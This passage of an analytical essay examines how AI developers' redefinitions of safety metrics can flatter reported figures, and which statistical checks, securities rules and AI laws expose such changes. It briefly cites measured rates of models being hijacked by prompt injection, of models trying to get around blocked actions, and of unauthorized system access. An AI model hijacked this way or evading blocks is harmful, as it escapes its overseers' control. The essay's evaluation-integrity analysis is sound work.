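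Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60 percent too small. Models usually give somewhat different answers each time, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistical tool for evaluations, notes that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Running the old model twice gives a rough idea of this variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models on the same questions and averaging several answers to each, which it finds can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

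By contrast, the effect of the new definition on these outputs has no sampling error. The new model failed 44 of all 1,000 prompts and 20 of the 800 core prompts, so leaving out the borderline prompts lowered its failure rate by exactly 1.9 points, from 4.4% to 2.5%. The drop might be slightly different with other prompts. Readers can therefore be sure that the new definition improved the published figure, even if they can't tell whether the model changed.

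### Comparing the headline with a wider total

Even without a full rescoring, a reader can look for a total that the redefinition does not affect. In the example, that total is the number of failures across all 1,000 prompts, which rose from 40 to 44. The Will Rogers phenomenon does not change this total, just as it does not change the average across all partners at a law firm.

*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) provides the figures for such a comparison. Hospital mortality fell by 24 percent on an index that adjusts for how ill patients are. Actual deaths fell by 5 percent while admissions rose by 8 percent, so deaths per admission fell by about 12 percent. The rest of the fall in the index came from a rise in predicted deaths per admission.

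This doesn't prove that the index exaggerated the improvement. If hospitals were treating sicker patients, the adjusted figure describes their performance better than the raw one. The larger the gap between a headline figure and a wider total, the more the result depends on the adjustment, and the more evidence the adjustment needs. Similarly, if an AI developer replaces easy test prompts with hard ones, total failures may rise even though the model has improved.

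### Results just inside a threshold

If nobody can control exactly where a result falls, roughly equal numbers should land just above and just below a threshold. A surplus on the favourable side suggests that someone adjusted the results or the rule. The simplest check is a binomial test, which treats each result near the threshold as a coin toss. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) explains that the test is exact, so it is valid even for small samples, and that it also works when scores can take only certain values.

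*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) applies this test to US Senate elections. Sixteen results fell just below the winning threshold and 25 just above it. In 41 flips of a fair coin, a split at least that uneven would occur 21 percent of the time, so the difference is not evidence of manipulation.

A developer may have only a few results close to a threshold in several years. With five, the test can't reach the 5 percent standard even if all of them pass, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way 6.25 percent of the time. With six, the figure is about 3 percent, so the test can reach the standard, but only if all six results fall on the same side of the threshold. The table shows how often the test would detect a developer whose methods raise the chance that a close result passes from 50 to 75 percent.

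| Results close to the threshold | Chance of detecting the manipulation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 40 | about 90% |

A single result, such as xAI's 49 percent against a limit of 50, therefore cannot show bunching. Combining results from several developers would give a larger sample, but their thresholds and tests differ. A large law firm would be a better subject, because it may have hundreds of partners whose pay is partly fixed, and many of them could be close to The American Lawyer's 50 percent line. But only the firm has the pay data.

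More data would not settle every case. Studies of p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks significant, have the same problem. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) notes that results can also cluster just past a cutoff because of the real effects under study. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) concludes that "small amounts of selection always have an alibi", because some plausible set of honest results would look much the same. Likewise, a developer's results could fall just past a threshold because it kept improving the model until it passed.

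Individual answers may be more useful to examine than whole models. Suppose a grader scores each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the developer counts 50 or more as a failure. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 might score between 45 and 55. If scores in that range were equally likely to fall on either side of 50, there would be less than a 1 percent chance of a split as uneven as 35 below and 15 above. But mildly harmful answers may simply be more common than severe ones, so the reader should check whether the old model's scores have the same pattern.

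### Rule changes close to a release

Some rule changes will come suspiciously soon before a release by chance alone. If a developer has four major releases a year at regular intervals, a change on a random date has about a 9 percent chance of falling in the eight days before one of them. The chance is much higher if minor products count as releases. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists eight recent system cards, model cards and addenda, including one for an image generator. If a developer publishes eight such documents in three months, the chance is about 70 percent. A timing test should therefore count only releases that the changed rule affects.

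It should also include every rule change. Critics notice changes made just before a release, so a list of their complaints will tend to contain short intervals between change and release. Zhu's archive would be a better starting point because it covers 19 pairs of consecutive framework versions. If every developer had four major releases a year, chance would put one or two of those revisions in the eight days before a release. Five or more would be hard to explain by chance.

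Even then, the explanation might be innocent, and rescoring provides stronger evidence than timing.

### Figures held by someone else

Dewey & LeBoeuf was exposed by figures that the magazine had not received from the firm. An outside testing company can provide a similar check on an AI developer's figures if it measures roughly the same thing.

In OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack a model), resistance rose from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent for Astra. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. The testing company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks of its own and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That rate fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Gray Swan's results confirm that Astra is harder to hijack, but a customer whose attackers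 can keep trying should expect more successful attacks than OpenAI's percentages suggest. OpenAI published Gray Swan's results in its system card, so they are less independent than results OpenAI had no say in releasing.

The two sets of results come from different attacks and different numbers of attempts, so neither disproves the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer come from comparing attack success rates that measure different things. When an outside figure differs from a developer's, the reader should first restate both under the same definition, as with Citi's and The American Lawyer's figures, and then look for another explanation only for the difference that remains.

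### Telling a justified revision from a self-serving one

Rescoring shows how a new definition changed a figure, but not whether the developer was right to adopt it. Five kinds of evidence help answer that question.

| Evidence | More typical of a justified revision | More typical of a self-serving one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Names a fault in the old definition that others can check | Gives a general aim, such as clarity |
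| Direction | Sometimes makes the developer's figures worse | Nearly always makes them better |
| Timing | The developer announces it before it has the new model's results | It appears together with those results |
| Restatement | The developer recalculates its earlier figures | The new figure stands next to an old one |
| Approval | People with no stake in the release approve it | The team releasing the model approves it |

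The stated reason for a change is the easiest part to write, so it deserves the least weight unless it is specific. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but Zhu found that it had reduced the minimum frequency of its framework reviews from every six months to every twelve. Meta was clearer about a more important change. Its changelog states that the response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which is specific enough for a reader to object to.

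OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench does well on most of these points. OpenAI gave a specific reason for it, published the formula in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, and recalculated the scores of earlier models. In that card, the adjustment also reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor from 3.0 points to 1.8. The adjustment later helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had published the rule by then. One remaining weakness is that OpenAI set the penalty by running its own models at different answer lengths. It has since acknowledged that the smaller GPT-6 models write answers shorter than the range it used.

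Outsiders seldom know who approved a revision. An internal safety committee is better placed than a product team to judge a revision impartially, though its members still work for the company. Artificial Analysis had no models of its own to promote when it removed easy questions from its knowledge test, which changed the scores of other companies' models.

Restatement is probably the most useful of the five, because a developer that still has its old outputs can do it with little work and readers can check the result. In the example, a restated comparison would show a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 percent instead of a fall from 4.0 to 2.5. The developer may still have a good reason to separate borderline prompts, since people disagree about the right answers to them.

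### False alarms

A figure can move even when neither the model nor the written definition has changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked people's votes on pairs of answers from 18 unchanged models. For 17 of them, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly, by an average of 1.40 points a month across the group. Anyone tracking one of these models alone would have concluded that it was getting worse, but the rise came mostly from people becoming harder to please. Subtracting the monthly trend in votes on other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.19 points.

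A developer can detect this by including an old, unchanged model in every new round of testing. AI graders need a similar check, since a company can update one without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends having the grader periodically rescore the same set of human-labelled answers. The answers and labels never change, so any change in the scores must come from the grader.

Updating a test can also make results appear to decline. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised several of its alignment tests and reran older models on them. On one, which measures how often a model tries to get around a blocked action, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5 to 7.3 percent. A new model that failed the revised test 6 percent of the time would look worse than Sol if compared with the old figure, even though it did better on the same test. OpenAI published both figures, so readers can compare results from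 the same version of the test.

Missing categories may have simple explanations too. The GPT-5.5 Instant card has no "violence" row because OpenAI had renamed it "gore", and no "harassment" row because OpenAI had merged it with "hate". The renaming did not affect the test, but the merger did, so a reader should not compare the new "hate" score with the one in an older card.

Automatic monitoring produces false alarms of its own. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of company documents, recorded a change to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card in August 2026, but the only difference was a link to another article. A hash can show that a file has changed, but someone still has to read the file to find out what changed.

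### When the outputs are private or the old test is gone

An outsider without the outputs can often work out what would have to be true for a claim to hold. Suppose the developer in the example published the 2.5 percent but not the results on the borderline prompts. Under the old definition, the new model's failure rate could be anything from 2.0 percent, if it failed none of the 200 borderline prompts, to 22 percent, if it failed them all. The rate is below the old model's 4.0 percent only if the new model failed fewer than 20 of them. The reader can then ask whether the borderline failure rate was below 10 percent, which the developer can answer without releasing any prompts.

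Outsiders can also run their own test while both models are available, though it detects large differences much more reliably than small ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 percent, a tester would need about 14,000 core prompts for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones. Nobody can collect the old model's answers after the developer withdraws it, so they are worth saving beforehand.

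Developers retire tests for good reasons, as OpenAI did when it withdrew SWE-bench Verified. Readers lose less if the old and new tests overlap for at least one release. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that recent models passed its standard test for forbidden content almost perfectly, so the test no longer gave a useful signal of small improvements. It still published the results. Such a test can still detect a decline. If models have been passing 99 percent of the prompts and a new one passes 95, something has probably gone wrong.

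If no model was run on both the old test and the new one, the two series of scores cannot be fairly joined. The old series ends with the last model run on the old test, the new series starts with the first model run on the new test, and neither test supports a claim of improvement between those two models. The Astra system card warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its own, because the policies, graders and data change over time.

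## Reporting and audit rules that make a redefinition visible

Outsiders can rescore two models under two definitions only if the developer has kept the right records and published enough of them. US securities rules already call for much of this information when a company changes how it calculates a performance figure, but AI laws call for less of it.

### What a developer would need to publish

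The developer in the earlier example excluded borderline prompts from its headline failure rate, so it reported 2.5 percent for its new model instead of 4.4 percent. It could have made this change and still given readers a fair comparison.

| Item | What the developer would publish | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts with totals | The old model failed 16 of 800 core prompts and 24 of 200 borderline ones. The new model failed 20 and 24. | Calculate the rate under either definition |
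| Dated definition | From 1 March, the headline rate covers core prompts only. The grader's instructions and number of attempts are attached. | Check which rule was in force for each result |
| Log of changes | The old rule, the new rule, the reason and who approved it | Find the change without comparing long documents |
| Restated results | 2.0 percent for the old model, next to 2.5 percent for the new one | Compare the models under one definition |
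| Overlap period | Both rates for at least the next release | See whether the two measures move together |

Most of this takes little extra work, because the developer must already have the counts to calculate its percentages. The developer also has to log any prompts that moved between categories, since the totals of 800 and 200 could stay the same while it swapped hard prompts for easy ones.

When a developer changes a measure, the minimum is to report one release under both the old and new versions. This shows the gap between the two for one model, but the gap may grow as models improve, as it did with the two versions of METR's time-horizon test. Readers could see that growth only because METR had run seven models on both versions.

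A developer can report all of these items without publishing dangerous prompts. It can release the counts and a dated hash of the prompt list, which an auditor could later check against the list.

### How securities rules treat a changed metric

In January 2020 the SEC issued guidance on performance metrics such as daily active users and sales per square foot (Federal Register, 2020). The guidance applies to management's discussion and analysis, the part of a filing in which managers explain the company's results. The SEC generally expects a company to define each metric and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it.

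A company that changes how it calculates a figure should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affects current and previously reported figures. If the change is significant enough, the company should also consider whether it needs to restate the earlier figures.

The words "should consider" leave companies a lot of freedom, and the advice on disclosing changes covers only material information. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important when deciding how to vote or invest. The guidance also doesn't call for an overlap period. But in one exchange quoted by JD Supra, SEC staff cited the guidance to a company that had discussed subscriber numbers on earnings calls, and the company agreed to add figures from earlier periods to its filings.

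Companies also need reliable internal procedures for producing material metrics, so that they calculate each metric the same way every time. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the company's disclosure procedures. An AI developer has no equivalent duty for a failure rate in a system card.

The SEC's examples of metrics include employee turnover, energy use and the number of data breaches, so the guidance covers more than sales figures. A count of incidents in which an AI model gained unauthorized access to a computer system is similar to a count of data breaches. Such a count is more likely to be material at a company that mainly sells AI models than at one that earns most of its money from advertising.

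A stricter rule, Regulation G, applies to financial figures that depart from Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the standard US accounting rules. According to Deloitte's *PART 244 — REGULATION G* (2003), a company that publishes such a figure must also give the closest GAAP figure and a reconciliation showing how to calculate one from the other. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) adds that an adjustment can be misleading even if no rule explicitly prohibits it. The staff give the example of a company that removes unusual charges from its profit but leaves in unusual gains. An AI developer does much the same if it looks for faulty tasks only among those its model failed.

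Regulation G does not cover benchmark scores or most other AI figures, because the SEC does not treat operating statistics, such as the number of subscribers, as financial measures. But a developer could use the same method. Suppose it advertises a score of 84.4 percent on a benchmark with 500 tasks:

| Step | Tasks solved | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, one attempt | 300 of 500 | 60.0% | |
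| Remove 50 tasks as faulty, including 10 solved | 290 of 450 | 64.4% | +4.4 points |
| Allow five attempts | 380 of 450 | 84.4% | +20.0 points |

The table shows that most of the difference comes from the extra attempts, not the exclusions. A reader who objects to only one change can also see roughly how much it matters.

But a reconciliation needs an agreed starting point. Accountants have GAAP, but AI developers have no standard way to measure a failure rate or the share of work done by AI. The 2020 guidance is easier to apply to such figures because it involves comparing a company's new method with its old one.

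### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and the shares began trading the next day. The SEC's declaration does not mean that it had checked the figures. The cover of the October filing says that no regulator has passed judgement on the filing's accuracy or adequacy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

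Anthropic's third-quarter results show why a reconciliation is useful. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent on revenue of $16.8 billion. According to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), the amended filing shows an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, which works out to a margin of about −3 percent.

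The loss included a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Adding that back gives a margin of about 8 percent. The remaining gap, roughly $0.4 billion, would have to come from other adjustments or differences between the preliminary and final figures. A reconciliation would list each adjustment.

Anthropic also gave figures in the amended filing for Claude's share of the company's code and for code output per engineer, 金融界 reported. If Anthropic uses such a figure in management's discussion, the 2020 guidance applies, and Anthropic would be expected to define a "contribution" and explain how it decides that Claude wrote one.

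Suppose Anthropic switches next year from counting contributions to counting lines of code, and Claude's reported share rises from 90 to 96 percent. If Claude had already written 95 percent of the lines in 2026, the rise under the new measure would be only one point. Under the guidance, Anthropic should consider publishing the 95 percent figure if the change is significant enough. Outside management's discussion, a company must still add any material information needed to keep a filing from being misleading.

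Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI disclosure, want the SEC to go further and require common definitions. Their main example is the token, the small piece of text that Anthropic uses to bill for most of its usage-based sales. The filing doesn't give the number of tokens processed or the revenue per token. Oil and gas producers must all use the same definitions to report their output, average prices and production costs.

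A common definition of a token matters because companies can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two developers each charge $3 to process the same documents, but the first counts 1 million tokens and the second counts 1.2 million. The first earns $3.00 per million tokens and the second $2.50, so the second looks cheaper although its customers pay the same.

Even under standard definitions, a reported figure can change in meaning. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and accounts for the leases more like investments, spreading the cost over time. Its reported profit is therefore changing in meaning, although the company has followed the same accounting rules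 throughout.

Securities rules also exist to protect investors, and a figure can matter greatly to public safety without affecting the share price. System cards are not part of securities filings, although general laws against securities fraud can apply to false statements made outside those filings.

### What AI laws require

California's SB 53 deals with safety more directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

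The 30 days start when the developer changes the rule, so a developer that rewrote a rule eight days before releasing a model could publish the new rule and the reasons for it as late as 22 days after the release. The law also does not require a marked-up copy or a statement of how the model would have been rated under the old rule.

When releasing a new model, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. Developers may redact sensitive material, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. That version could help an investigator later, though the law doesn't require developers to keep the model's answers to each test question.

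SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The prohibition could cover a misleading rating for biological weapons, but would not normally cover a misleading hallucination rate. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and a developer that adopts a generous new definition may well meet both conditions.

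California's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments reduced this maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to the California State Assembly. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter, so such a fine would hardly affect a large developer's finances, though the publicity and a court case might matter more.

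Employee protections may be more useful for detecting redefinitions that outsiders would never notice. Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General that they reasonably believe it has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

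Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows SB 53 on framework changes and misleading statements. FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that earlier drafts included higher penalties and outside audits.

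The main difference from California's law is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. It could perhaps require developers to provide counts or restated results, which California leaves up to them.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a log of changes. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Each time a signatory updates its safety framework, it must add a changelog with the date, a version number, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. The full document goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

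The AI Act has much larger penalties than the state laws. A fine can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so 3 percent would be $138 million.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Largely follows California | Changelog to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
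| False statements | Prohibited for catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception | Largely follows California | Fines for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information |
| Outside checks | Report how far outside evaluators took part | No mandatory audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

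None of the three clearly requires a developer to restate earlier test results after changing a definition.

### Outside testers and auditors

Voluntary reporting standards could fill part of that gap. STREAM, the proposed standard for chemical and biological tests, would give readers many of the details they need to interpret a result. But it mainly covers how to describe a single evaluation. A developer could describe its tests fully in two successive system cards, and readers still couldn't compare the results if the definition had changed between them.

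The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can provide an independent comparison by running its own tests on models from several developers. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published results for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release alongside the previous version and two OpenAI models. Anthropic could not have improved its position in that comparison by changing a definition in its own system card. The institute also publishes Inspect, free testing software that logs each run, including the settings that developers often leave out of their reports.

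But the institute depends on developers for early access, and it does not publish everything it finds. Its tests measure what a model can do but don't check whether the developer counted its own failures correctly. Checking the count requires access to the developer's records, like the access Citi had to law firms' accounts.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, wants auditors to have that kind of access. Its January 2026 proposal describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length and access to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A fairly basic audit could confirm that a published total matches the test logs, but finding tests that a developer ran and never mentioned would take deeper access.

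Some developers may accept closer inspection. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as committing the company to evaluators who work inside it, while most of the filing's other ideas for slowing AI development would depend on the whole industry. If these evaluators could see definitions and results before a release, they could report a redefinition while there was still time to object.

### Audits against a developer's own rules

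Gallagher objects that an audit proves little if the developer has written weak rules for itself, and gives Anthropic as an example. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the framework defines levels of risk but does not commit the company to particular safeguards at each level. Its requirements are easy to meet, so an auditor would probably conclude that Anthropic had met them.

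Anthropic explained that its compliance framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy for what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. The distinction is reasonable, since a company may want to try out a strict rule without risking a fine each time it revises the rule.

SB 53 gives every large developer a reason to do the same. The law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise creates a legal risk that a vague one mostly avoids. A developer that promises never to release a model that fails more than 5 percent of a test clearly breaks that promise if it releases one that fails 6 percent. The same release would not clearly break a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards. The compliance document is therefore good evidence that the law rewards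 vagueness, but weak evidence that Anthropic acted in bad faith.

The law still partly covers a promise that a developer moves out of its compliance document. SB 53 separately prohibits false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whatever document they appear in. Anthropic could break that rule by falsely claiming to have applied a safeguard from its voluntary policy, but not merely by dropping the safeguard and announcing the change.

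The objection is therefore strong against an audit that checks only whether a developer followed its framework, but weaker against an audit of the figures themselves. Dewey's first profit figure for 2011 was far too high whether or not PEP was a good measure, and an auditor could have found the error without a better definition of a partner. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a model failed 20 of 800 prompts, and that the developer had removed 200 others from the total, even if the test was a poor measure of safety.

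### Who should write the definitions

Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit with technical expertise, writes GAAP under SEC oversight. An equivalent body for AI could set one definition of a failed safety test for all developers. This would remove most of their room to change the definition in their own favor and make them easier to compare.

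A standards body might also be too slow to approve benchmarks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, and OpenAI then stopped recommending the benchmark. If approval took two years, a benchmark might no longer be useful by the time it was approved. Rules for reporting benchmark results, such as giving the number of attempts, would last much longer than the benchmarks.

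Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed using competition to help regulation keep up with AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to develop the technical methods for achieving them. A regulator with better tests could replace one whose tests had become too easy.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to oversee the regulators as well as license them. Competing regulators might also define the same figure differently. If one counted partial answers as failures and another did not, two equally safe models could have reported failure rates of 10 and 4 percent. The government could reduce this problem by requiring all licensed regulators to report a few shared measures.

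Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, sees SB 53's lack of detailed standards as a possible strength. He thinks that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but argues that developers have a poor record when they write their own rules. Both points seem right, because early legal definitions could be bad and developers have a financial interest in generous ones.

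Rules about changing a definition could address much of both concerns. The SEC's 2020 guidance lets a company choose how to define a subscriber, but sets out what it should consider disclosing when that definition changes. A legislature could similarly let AI developers choose their own thresholds. Before releasing a model that benefits from a changed threshold, a developer would have to publish the change, the reasons for it, and the rating the model would have received under the old text.
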